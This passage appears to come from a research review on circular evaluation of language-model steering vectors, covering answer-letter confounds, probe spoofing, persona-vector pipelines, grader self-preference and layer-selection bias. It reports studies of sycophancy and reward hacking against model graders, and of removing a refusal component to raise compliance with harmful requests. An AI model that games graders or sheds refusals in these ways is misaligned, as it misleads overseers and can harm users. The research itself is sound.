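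They measured each tendency as a change in the difference between two letters' log probabilities, averaged over four models and three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected). They subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. Under the new lettering, the change was 3.00 in favour of the old letters, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 20. The change for the intended meaning was −0.33, which multiplies the ratio by about 0.7, so on average the vectors made the judgements they were built to promote slightly less likely.

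| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect on old letters | Effect on intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Letters and meaning both contribute to these figures, and a rough calculation can separate them. Suppose a vector adds L to the difference between its two old letters and m to the difference between its two intended meanings, and each part leaves the third option unchanged. In the second row, the letter part of the taboo-to-expected vector raises C by L/2 and lowers A by L/2. The meaning part raises A by m/2 and lowers B by m/2. The effect on meaning, which compares A with B, should be m − L/2. The effect on the old letters, which compares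 C with A, should be L − m/2. The same formulas hold for the other two vectors and for the third row, where every label has also moved to a new letter.

Averaging the second and third rows and solving gives L ≈ 3.6 and m ≈ 1.2. Their sum, 4.8, is close to the 4.63 the researchers measured with the original lettering. By this estimate, about three quarters of the original gain came from the letters.

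Other explanations fit less well. The researchers also varied the order of the rows to test whether the vectors followed an option's position on the page, and the letters mattered more than the rows in every model. Replacing A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 weakened the effect without removing it. In the Mistral model, it fell from 4.68 to 0.97 and 0.32, respectively. Confusion about the new lettering is also an unlikely cause, because all the models beat chance under every lettering before steering, and the letters still had the larger effect on questions that a model had answered correctly under all six letterings. However, one of the four models, Qwen 2.5, followed meaning more than letters in this larger set of tests.

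### The part of the vector that moves the letters

The researchers then looked for the part of each vector that was responsible. For many prompts, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the hidden activation would most alter the model's preference between two letters. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, were enough to summarise these sensitivities. They split each steering vector into a part within the space those directions span and a part at right angles to it.

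The first part contained only 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3 percent of its effect on the old letters. The second part contained the other 84.6 percent and kept 1.0 percent of the effect. The second part also had even less effect on the intended meaning than the full vector did, so discarding the letter part didn't uncover a hidden control for social judgement.

A vector built from the letter sensitivities alone, without any contrast between taboo and expected situations, had about twice the full vector's effect on the old letters. The researchers also tried taking activations at the end of the scenario, before the question or the options appeared. This reduced the letter effect by 98.3 percent, but it also reduced the already small effect on meaning.

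### Where meaning prevails

The results differ on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that people have labelled bad, ok or good. Averaged over the four models, the vectors followed the intended meaning more than the old letters under all five new letterings. For example, when A stood for bad, B for good and C for ok, the effect on the models' answer probabilities was 0.196 for the intended meaning and 0.102 for the old letters.

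This shows that answer letters don't always dominate, but it doesn't show what made the difference. The Social Chemistry vectors contrasted different actions, whereas NormBank contrasts the same behaviour in different situations. The Social Chemistry vectors also came from layers near the middle of three of the four models, while the main NormBank vectors came from about three quarters of the way through. NormBank vectors built at the halfway point also followed meaning slightly more than letters, so the choice of layer may explain part of the contrast.

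On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, steering followed the letters more than the meaning on average, though with Qwen it again followed the meaning. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a different steering method, gave the same ordering on NormBank. ITI steers only the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) whose outputs best predict the concept.

Extracting a vector under each of the six letterings and averaging them can reduce the problem, because the letters largely cancel. With the averaged vector, the gain under the original lettering fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but the gain when the model had to complete its answer with the label word itself rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Label words aren't a neutral test either, since a vector made from the bare words, without any scenario, raised the same score by 2.62. Neither the original nor the averaged vectors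 reliably helped the models distinguish situations where a behaviour was more acceptable from those where it was less so.

### Multiple-choice scores against free text

The same paper compares multiple-choice scores with free writing. The researchers took the vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy that Panickssery and colleagues had published for two Llama 2 models. They generated 918 free-text replies, and three model graders rated each one from 0 to 10 for the behaviour. Two people rated 180 of the replies without knowing which were steered, and a third person settled large disagreements. The human scores correlated at 0.93 with the median of the three graders' scores.

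| Behaviour | Multiple choice, 13B model | Multiple choice, 7B model | Free text, average of both (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 3.81 | 2.82 | +1.60 (0.84 to 2.44) |
| Refusal | 3.76 | 2.80 | −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18) |
| Sycophancy | −0.66 | −0.29 | +1.11 (0.57 to 1.75) |

The columns use different units and strengths, so only the directions of the effects can be compared. The refusal vector made the models much more likely to select the refusing answer but didn't make them refuse more in free text. The sycophancy vector showed the opposite pattern. A researcher who relied on multiple choice would have kept a refusal vector with no measurable effect on free text and rejected a sycophancy vector that worked there.

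The answer letters don't explain the refusal result, because swapping A and B left the multiple-choice effect almost unchanged. Choosing a refusal from two options is a different task from writing one. The free-text measure may also be faulty. One of the graders, GPT-5.1, recorded no change in refusal, which could happen if the unsteered replies were already at one end of its scale.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

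Using a probe's direction both to steer and to score has a flaw similar to the one in the word-vector studies. Let μ be a direction that detects a concept, so that μᵀh is higher for texts that contain it. Steering along μ changes the probe's score to

μᵀ(h + αμ) = μᵀh + α‖μ‖²

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. For any positive strength α, the score rises by α‖μ‖², whatever the model goes on to write. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, call this geometric spoofing. They also found directions that detect a concept well but suppress it when added.

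An air conditioner illustrates how this could happen. High power use usually indicates a hot day, but turning the air conditioner up cools the room. A language model component might likewise become active when a concept is present because it suppresses that concept. This is only one possible mechanism, and Torop and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause.

One study covered three models and five concepts, including refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking. For each attention head, the researchers computed a mean-difference vector and measured how well it separated texts with the concept from texts without it, using AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. They then steered each high-scoring head alone at more than 40 strengths and recorded the model's multiple-choice answers. One vector in Qwen 2.5 detected wealth-seeking with an AUC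 of 0.97, yet adding more of it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking.

Torop and colleagues found three such inverted vectors for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept. They searched for these vectors and kept the strongest, so the 45 examples show that inversion occurs in all three models but not how common it is. Both the vectors and the scores also depended on answer letters, so an effect on the letters could be mistaken for an effect on meaning.

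Their next experiment is stronger evidence that inversion affects steering in practice. For each steered head, they measured how steering changed the scores of later heads that also detected the concept. They classified the vector as inverted if those scores tended to fall. This rule was right for 81 percent of the 90 vectors they had tested individually, half of them inverted and half normal.

They then applied the rule to ITI, which steers many heads at once and assumes that a direction which detects a concept also promotes it. Reversing the vectors the rule identified improved the results in 27 of 30 tests, by 0.9 to 138 percent. These tests used free text and a model grader, so neither the probe's algebra nor a preference for answer letters explains the improvement. Scores from later heads therefore provided information that the steered head's own score could not.

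### When an activation classifier and a model grader agree

Some studies score an intervention with both a model grader and a classifier trained on activations. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) developed a method that moves activations along a curved path instead of a straight line. They tested it on two small models, targeting traits that included humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness. A model grader rated the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on activations and applied them to the steered model's last layer, at the last token of each reply. They report that the classifiers performed similarly to the grader.

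The classifier and the grader together give better evidence than a probe's score at the steered layer. In the smaller model, the researchers steered at layer 10 and read the classifier at the end, after later layers could have counteracted the change. The grader received only text, so its scores couldn't rise merely because the activations had moved. Agreement between the two makes it less likely that the result comes from a fault in only one of them.

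But the classifier isn't fully separate from the intervention. The method alters the activation at every generated token, including the one the classifier reads, and the residual stream carries that change to the last layer. A cleaner test would run the finished reply through the unsteered model and apply the classifier to that model's activations.

The classifier and the model grader could also agree because they respond to the same surface marker. Raval and colleagues had a language model write pairs of replies, one with almost none of the trait and one full of it. In their example for excitement, the neutral reply is a single plain sentence about learning photography, and the excited one is a long paragraph full of capitals and exclamation marks. A vector built from such pairs can add exclamation marks to a model's replies, which the classifier can learn to detect and the model grader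 may well count as a sign of excitement. This matters less for excitement, which consists partly of such expressions, than it would for honesty.

Raval and colleagues plot the classifier's scores against steering strength but don't report how well the two instruments' scores agree on individual replies. If both scores tend to rise with strength, their curves will look alike even if the highest excitement scores at a given strength go to different replies. Comparing the scores at a fixed strength would remove that common cause, but it wouldn't reveal a marker that raises both scores.

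## Using one description and one model to build and grade the intervention

When researchers steer a model with a probe's weights and score the results with the same probe, the overlap is easy to see because the same weights appear in both calculations. It is harder to see when a language model writes the training material from a short description and a model grader scores the results against a rubric based on that description. Persona vectors start from such a description, while sparse-autoencoder features are given one after training.

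### The persona-vector pipeline

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary of their work, the researcher supplies only the trait's name and a description, and an automated pipeline builds the vector. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the pipeline to ten personality traits. From each description, a model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), 40 questions meant to bring out the trait, and a rubric for rating it from 0 to 100.

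| Step | Model that performs it | What the step reuses |
|---|---|---|
| Write the prompts, questions and rubric | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The trait description |
| Answer the questions under each prompt | The model to be steered | The prompts and half of the questions |
| Discard unsuitable replies | GPT-4.1-mini | Its ratings of the trait |
| Subtract the mean activations | None | The remaining replies |
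| Grade the steered replies | GPT-4.1-mini | The rubric, with the other half of the questions |

Chen and colleagues sampled ten replies to each question under each prompt. Five trait prompts and five opposing prompts, each used with 20 questions, therefore give 1,000 replies of each kind before filtering. Two later studies describe the filter. *Neural Transparency* (2025) keeps a reply to a trait prompt if GPT-4.1-mini rates it above 50, and a reply to an opposing prompt if the rating is below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence rating of at least 50.

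The description influences both the system prompts and the rubric. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapts the pipeline, gives an example prompt for evil that describes a man called Alex whose words are "crafted not to persuade, but to wound". A model that follows this prompt will probably write like a film villain, and the vector will contain that style along with any harmful intent. If the rubric reflects the same picture of evil, the grader will score theatrical menace high and might score ruinous advice low when its tone is calm and friendly.

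Using the same description to build and grade the intervention can make one interpretation of the trait look like the whole trait. It can't raise the score by itself, because the vector still has to change the replies in a way the rubric covers.

Holding out half of the questions shows that the vector works beyond the ones used to build it. But the same model wrote all 40 to bring out the trait, so the scores probably overstate how often the trait would appear in everyday use. The questions alone can't create a difference between steered and unsteered replies, because both sets of replies answer the same questions.

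Filtering is a more direct form of reuse, because the grader selects the data used to build the vector and later scores the vector's effects. In the model S = aT + bM + e, keeping the replies with high scores selects for the marker M as well as the trait T. Suppose that T and M vary independently among the replies to trait prompts, each with a standard deviation of one, and that S = 0.6T + 0.4M. Keeping the top-scoring half raises the average T by 0.66 and the average M by 0.44. If both increases carry over to the steered text, the filter adds 0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.57, to the final score, and 31 percent of that comes from the marker.

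The marker's share is b²/(a² + b²) in general. Because b is squared, the filter always favours whatever the grader scores higher. If the grader gives lower scores to replies with a marker, the filter will remove the marker from the vector's data, and the grader will later reward its absence. But the filter acts only by discarding replies, so if nearly every reply to a trait prompt scores above 50, the filtered and unfiltered vectors will be almost identical. A researcher can check this by computing both. Feng and colleagues also use the grader's scores to choose the layer.

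One of their experiments varied the model that writes the system prompts. They built vectors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested them on PersonalityBench, where the maximum score is 10. Vectors from Claude's prompts scored 9.60, those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's prompts 9.28, and those from a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model's prompts 8.93. Simply asking for the trait scored 8.39. The method doesn't depend on one particular model to write the prompts. But the trait definitions stayed the same throughout, so the experiment didn't test how a different definition would affect the results.

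### Labels for sparse-autoencoder features

Training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unlabeled directions, called features. A language model then reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a short label. To score the label, researchers have a language model, often the same one, use it to predict where the feature is active in other text. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies this method to the neurons of a network built for easy interpretation. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons, then used only its description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6 percent of the time for the new network and 56.5 percent for an ordinary one.

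Using one model for both jobs is less harmful here than in steering. The model may interpret its own vague labels more accurately than another reader would, which would inflate the score. But the correct answers come from the network's activations, which the labelling model can't influence, so a plainly wrong label will fail. Scores also depend on the choice of test passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random passages than on a mixture that included the most strongly activating ones, although the learned features still outperformed the baselines.

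A label that predicts when a feature is active may still be a poor target for steering. AxBench scores every method against such labels. It builds its prompts and simplest steering vectors from the label, but a sparse autoencoder's feature exists before it is labeled, and amplifying it may have a different effect. Similarly, some of the vectors that Torop and colleagues tested detected a concept but suppressed it when used for steering. An inaccurate label therefore lowers the sparse autoencoder's score without hurting the competing methods. This may partly explain why Jørgensen and Hansen got better results by choosing features more carefully.

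In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high label score shows that a feature reflects something the network learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activated the feature. Trained and random networks received similar scores in the larger models, but the gap was clearer in the smallest ones.

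In a control condition, Heap and colleagues gave a trained network a new random input vector for each occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent representation. The scores fell almost to chance, which means that Llama wasn't just approving whatever it had written. The labels for random networks seem to have passed because the features were simple and tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to more varied text.

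A feature that detects a particular word requires no learning, because even a random network receives words as input. But a random network can't write coherent text, so turning up the feature couldn't make it write about that word's subject. A label can therefore accurately describe what activates a feature and still be no guide to how the feature affects the output.

### Naming a vector after its effects

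Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (September 2026) avoid that problem in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* by naming each direction after its effect on the model's writing. To split a steering vector into separate concepts, they paired activations from two datasets, such as unsafe and safe replies, and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. This gave 16 candidate directions for each combination of model, layer and dataset.

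They steered the model along each direction on ten everyday instructions. GPT-5.4 compared the steered replies with unsteered ones and named the difference, for example "Explosives-related language". A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, then rated from 0 to 2 how well steered replies to 128 other instructions matched the name, using a rubric adapted from AxBench. Directions that were relevant to the dataset and averaged above 1 went to a panel of model graders, which removed duplicates.

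In this design, the name can't be the wrong target, because it comes from the result. A high rating shows that the direction has a consistent effect that GPT-5.4 can describe, but not that anyone could have predicted it. This design is reasonable for discovering what a vector contains, but it would be circular to present the same rating as evidence that the researchers achieved an effect they chose in advance.

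The filter also affects the comparison with ordinary steering vectors. Hiramatsu and colleagues measured consistency by having a grader name the main concept that steering added to each reply, then calculating how similar the names were. Their directions were more consistent than the ordinary difference-of-means vector in seven of eight settings. But they had already discarded directions with inconsistent effects, so they repeated the procedure with 16 differences drawn at random from the autoencoder's training data. At least one of these passed the filter in seven settings.

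| Average over those seven settings | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Ordinary vector | 0.24 |
| Random differences that passed the filter | 0.30 |
| Autoencoder directions that passed the filter | 0.42 |

So filtering random candidates reproduced about a third of the improvement. The autoencoder also yielded more usable directions, as 36 of its directions survived the filter across all eight settings, compared with 13 of the random candidates.

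Another experiment tested a prediction based on the names. Some directions from the "unsafe" vector had names such as "Claims the request is illegal or prohibited", which suggested that the vector also contained a tendency to refuse. If so, removing that part should make the model comply with more harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures such compliance, one Qwen model scored 0.018 without steering, 0.057 with the unsafe vector, and 0.352 after Hiramatsu and colleagues removed the refusal part. The increase was smaller in two other settings and absent in the fourth. Because the naming didn't use compliance with harmful requests, the large rise in the first setting is better evidence for the name than a high rating would be. Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels to check the names against.

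### When the grader also wrote the training text

A grader may also favour an intervention because the grader wrote the text used to build it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in ordinary fine-tuning. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then graded the students against one another.

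The preference leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher, w₁, with the rate it gets from the rival student's teacher, w₂. For each student the score is

(w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

and Li and colleagues average the results for the two students. Because both win rates concern the same student's answers, a good student doesn't score higher merely for being good. A score of 23.6 percent means that a student's win rate is about 1.6 times as high with its own teacher as with the other one.

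The table shows results for students based on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers.

| Grader | How the student used the teacher's output | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | Fine-tuning on its answers | 23.6% |
| Another model from the same series | Fine-tuning on its answers | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the family | Fine-tuning on its answers | 2.8% |
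| The teacher itself | Training on its choices between pairs of answers | 5.2% |
| The teacher itself | Four of its answers as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

There was little or no leakage with GPT-4o and Llama as teachers. The score was −0.1 percent for Mistral students and 1.7 percent for Qwen students, perhaps because the two teachers have similar preferences. Leakage was greater on subjective questions than on mathematics, so judgments of personality traits may be especially vulnerable.

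The teachers recognised their students' writing no better than chance, but a small trained classifier identified the teacher from a student's answer 82.4 percent of the time. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style without changing their content. For the GPT and Gemini pair, this lowered the leakage score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Much of the preference therefore seems to come from surface features that students pick up from their teachers.

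How far this applies to steering depends on how researchers build the vector. In the persona-vector pipeline, Claude writes the prompts, but the model to be steered writes the replies that supply the activations. That most resembles the last row of the table, where there was no leakage. In AxBench, the model that later grades the results writes both the positive and the negative examples, so subtracting them largely removes its general style but leaves its stock words for the concept. *Preference Leakage* doesn't test steered models, so the 23.6 percent figure can't serve as an estimate for them.

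### Self-preference

A related problem is self-preference, in which a grader favours its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this with medical questions and found that every grader ranked its own model's answers higher than the other graders did, by 1.22 positions on average. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested graders that handle images as well as text and also found self-preference in every model.

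Some reported self-preference has another cause. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often test for it on questions the grader got wrong. Those questions tend to be hard for the grader, so it may choose the wrong answer out of uncertainty, regardless of which model wrote it. As a control, they replaced the grader's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model.

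On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave its own inferior answers a 39.1 percent chance of winning, only 6.8 points more than it gave the substitutes. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model gave its own inferior answers a 43.5 percent chance, 22.9 points more than it gave the substitutes. Across the four earlier studies that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

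The smaller, corrected figure is the relevant one for circularity, because uncertainty about hard questions makes a grader less accurate without making it favour its own work. The remaining self-preference is difficult to remove. *Breaking the Mirror* applied steering vectors to the graders, which countered unjustified self-preference in up to 97 percent of cases but made verdicts unstable where a grader's preference for its own answer was legitimate.

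### Graders from the same family

Steering studies seldom use the steered model as the grader, but the grader may belong to the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used graders from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) to compare answers from all four, but never gave a grader its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues compared the support that one family's answers received from different graders. Qwen's answers got 62.0 percent support from the Qwen grader and 54.4 percent from the others, while Yi's got 49.7 percent from the Yi grader and 42.1 percent from the others. Both families had an advantage of 7.6 points, and the range over all four families was 3.4 to 8.4. The more obvious measure is how much more support a grader gives its own family than it gives the others, but this mostly reflected the quality of the answers. Qwen seemed heavily biased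 by that measure, at 16.0 points, because its answers were the best in the set, and Yi seemed unbiased, at −0.4, because its answers were the worst.

The family effect remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgments of quality. Familiar wording may explain much of it. Graders could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for predictability reduced the effect by 61 percent.

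*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, October 2026) found no such advantage. The researchers fine-tuned a Granite model and a Qwen model to coach dental hygiene students. A larger Granite model and a larger Qwen model graded 200 replies from each coach on seven measures, with a Gemma model as a neutral control. On each measure, the researchers calculated the gap between the two coaches' scores for each grader and compared it with Gemma's gap, which gave 14 comparisons. Five favoured the grader's own family, but none of these differed detectably from zero. The only clear difference was on correctness, where the Qwen grader favoured the Granite coach.

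They also looked for preference leakage. Claude Sonnet 5 had written the training data for both coaches, so a Claude grader might have become more generous, relative to GPT-6.1 Sol, as the amount of training data grew. On correctness, the difference between the two graders rose by 0.109 for the Qwen coach and fell by 0.053 for the Granite coach. The difference did not rise for both coaches on any measure. This test would miss leakage that was already complete after the smallest training set, which had 1,000 examples.

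The two studies are compatible. Awuni and colleagues made graders choose between answers, which can reveal a slight preference, whereas DeShong and colleagues had them rate each answer separately. Their Granite grader gave at least 80 percent of answers the best possible score on every measure, so it could show little favouritism. Both coaches had also trained on Claude's writing, which may have replaced some of their own families' style. DeShong and colleagues warn that failing to detect a bias doesn't show that it is absent.

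Researchers who study steering most often compare a model with its steered version, so a constant bonus for family resemblance cancels out. The bonus matters more when they compare models from different families, or when steering changes how much the text resembles the family's usual writing. Strong steering may make text less predictable to a grader from the same family, and the grader would then understate the effect.

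### Changing the grader while keeping the description

The original persona-vector pipeline uses models from different companies. Anthropic's Claude writes the materials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini grades the responses, and the steered models come from Alibaba and Meta. Similarities between models from the same family are therefore unlikely to explain its results, but every step still relies on the same trait description.

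The difference is easier to see if the grader's taste for a marker has two parts. For grader k, let

bₖ = r + fₖ

where r is the part that comes from the rubric's wording and fₖ is the part specific to that model. Switching to another company's model changes fₖ, and averaging over several graders makes the model-specific parts partly cancel. Neither affects r, because every grader receives the same rubric.

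Feng and colleagues had models from three companies grade the same steered replies using the same protocol. These are the scores for the trait they call careless.

| Grader | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 82.5 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 84.0 | 96.6 |

Such close agreement makes it unlikely that one model's peculiarities caused the increase. But Feng and colleagues define a careless person as, among other things, "comfortable with improvisation and minimal planning". A steered model that advises users not to plan would fit that definition, so all three graders could rate it as highly careless even if its own answers contained no more mistakes than before. Another grader using the same rubric would probably agree. Feng and colleagues name circularity as a concern and also collected ratings from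 human experts, but they gave the experts the same rubric as the model graders.

Counting mistakes in the steered model's answers to arithmetic or proofreading tasks would test carelessness without relying on the description. If the error rate didn't rise, the three graders' agreement would show only that the model had started to sound careless.

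## Choosing layer and strength by the grader's score

A grader can also influence an intervention after the steering vector exists. Feng and colleagues used their grader's scores to choose a layer. Most steering studies run a similar search, because a vector that works at one layer and strength may do nothing or spoil the text at another. If researchers report the winning setting's score from that same search, it will be too high on average. Chance probably raised the score, and the winning setting may also be the one that benefits most from the grader's mistakes.

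The searches are often large. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried 22 layers at five strengths each, or 110 steered runs per behaviour. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), which steers language models that play a user, used a model grader to score 31 layers at three strengths, with 100 requests for each of the 93 combinations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) swept 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at several strengths, using 40 test prompts for one of its traits.

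### Double dipping

Double dipping means using the same data to select what to analyse and to analyse it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that the practice was common in brain imaging. A scan measures activity in around 100,000 small volumes, called voxels, and researchers often select only a few to study.

For their main demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used scans of people looking at pictures of objects and judging whether each object was animate in one task, or pleasant in the other. They used all the scans to select voxels whose activity differed between conditions. They then split the scans into halves, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the task and the type of object with over 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent.

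They then replaced the brain data with random numbers and got equivalent results. When they corrected the voxel selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that finding had come entirely from the selection. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75 percent but remained significant, so that finding was real but exaggerated.

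The split between training and test data didn't help, because the test data had already influenced the choice of voxels. The search in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* has the same weakness because it uses grades from the evaluation questions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one such analysis in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, though they thought many of the distortions might be small.

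### How much luck adds

Suppose a researcher compares ten settings on a scale from 0 to 2, and none of them has any effect. Each setting's average score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is about the error from averaging 50 answers whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.7.

The chance that one error is below x is Φ(x/0.10), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the chance that all ten are below x is Φ(x/0.10)¹⁰. This equals one half when x is 0.15, so the best score is at least 0.15 too high in half of such searches. The expected excess is also about 0.15. The best score is too low only if all ten errors are negative, which happens once in 1,024 searches.

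Luck inflates the best score more when more settings are searched, but correlated errors reduce this inflation. Errors correlate when the settings answer the same questions, or when neighbouring layers produce similar text. If every pair of settings has errors with correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because an error shared by all the settings doesn't change which one scores highest.

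| Settings compared | Excess, independent errors | Excess, ρ = 0.5 | Excess, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 110 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Luck also matters less when the settings really differ. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated 2,000 datasets and calculated an ordinary 90 percent confidence interval for whichever candidate looked best. The interval contained that candidate's true value less than 1 percent of the time when the candidates did not really differ, 78 percent when they differed moderately, and 89 percent when they differed by a large amount.

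*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* similarly justifies its small test sets by noting that the differences between layers were large relative to the variance. This is a good argument for ruling out bad layers, but a weaker one for choosing among the best few settings, which may be almost equally good, so that which one scores highest is due to chance.

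Some gains are too large for luck to explain. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, all three ratings responded strongly to steering at layers 11 to 13. One of them peaked near 4.7, while the overall score without steering was 1.51. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 1, luck would raise the best score among 93 settings by only about 0.25.

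### One strength for everything, or one per concept

The amount of luck also depends on how many answers each choice is based on. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) test other languages and smaller training sets in their evaluation suite, SteerScope. For these tests, they give each method the single strength with the highest average AxBench-style score on the full evaluation set. They acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

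Choosing the strength by the grader's score probably inflates that score only slightly. Each average covers 500 concepts with ten instructions each, or 5,000 answers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of each average is about 0.01, and choosing the best of 14 strengths adds less than 0.02. Yang and colleagues also kept the chosen strength fixed in later tests, whose results they had not used to choose it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report the largest changes from a sweep of layers and strengths, but each average in their sweep covers 1,000 prompts, so chance can again add little.

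Choosing a separate strength for each concept is riskier. Cowley and colleagues score each vector by its highest result over 15 strengths, using 12 prompts. With the same spread of individual scores, the error would be 0.20, and the best of 15 independent results would be 0.35 too high. Averaging over many vectors wouldn't remove this excess, because each vector's score is already a maximum.

The true excess is likely to be smaller because the errors are correlated. An answer that never mentions the concept also scores exactly zero, so random error can do little to raise the score of a completely ineffective vector. Cowley and colleagues also use the scores only to confirm that their vectors work, and exclude none of them. They could run only nine strengths and six prompts on two larger models, so they re-scored the smallest model on the same reduced set. A maximum over 15 strengths tends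 to be higher than a maximum over nine, which would have given the smallest model an unfair advantage.

### What fresh prompts leave behind

In the model S = aT + bM + e, grading the chosen setting on new prompts removes the luck in e but not the grader's bias toward the marker M. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly divides a model grader's score into true quality, bias and noise.

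Suppose again that none of ten settings affects the target. This time the marker's contribution, bm, and the random error each vary around zero from setting to setting, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best score will be about 0.22 too high, half of it from the random error and half from the marker. On new prompts, the random error averages out and the expected excess falls to 0.11. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce it further, because the chosen setting puts the marker into new answers too.

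Gao and colleagues studied a stronger form of selection in 2022. In one of their methods, called best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and keeps the one that a proxy reward model scores highest. They found that the score from the "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment, followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants (this α is unrelated to steering strength) and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. R rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls.

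Random noise in the proxy wouldn't normally produce that fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, stricter selection would raise the gold score more slowly than the proxy's but never lower it. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different form or the selected answers were exploiting the proxy in some other way. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers have since found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

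Gao and colleagues selected from as many as 60,000 answers. Choosing among 110 steering settings is much milder selection, so it is less likely to lower true quality on its own. But strong steering can make a model write text it would otherwise hardly ever produce, and a grader's errors on such text may be unusually large.

*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) shows that new prompts don't solve the problem for current model graders either. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training, and every 20 steps both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers on a benchmark separate from the training data. The gap between the two graders in the medical experiment, described earlier, was therefore measured on new prompts. In the science experiment, the score Claude gave had fallen 21.5 points below its peak by step 600.

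A constant difference in strictness between the graders can't explain one score falling while the other rises. The paper acknowledges that Claude's own errors could still have changed as the graded model's writing changed, so it also examines which criteria GPT-4o-mini credited too readily. It reports signs that the graded model had learned template-like shortcuts.

### A selector that also keeps the score

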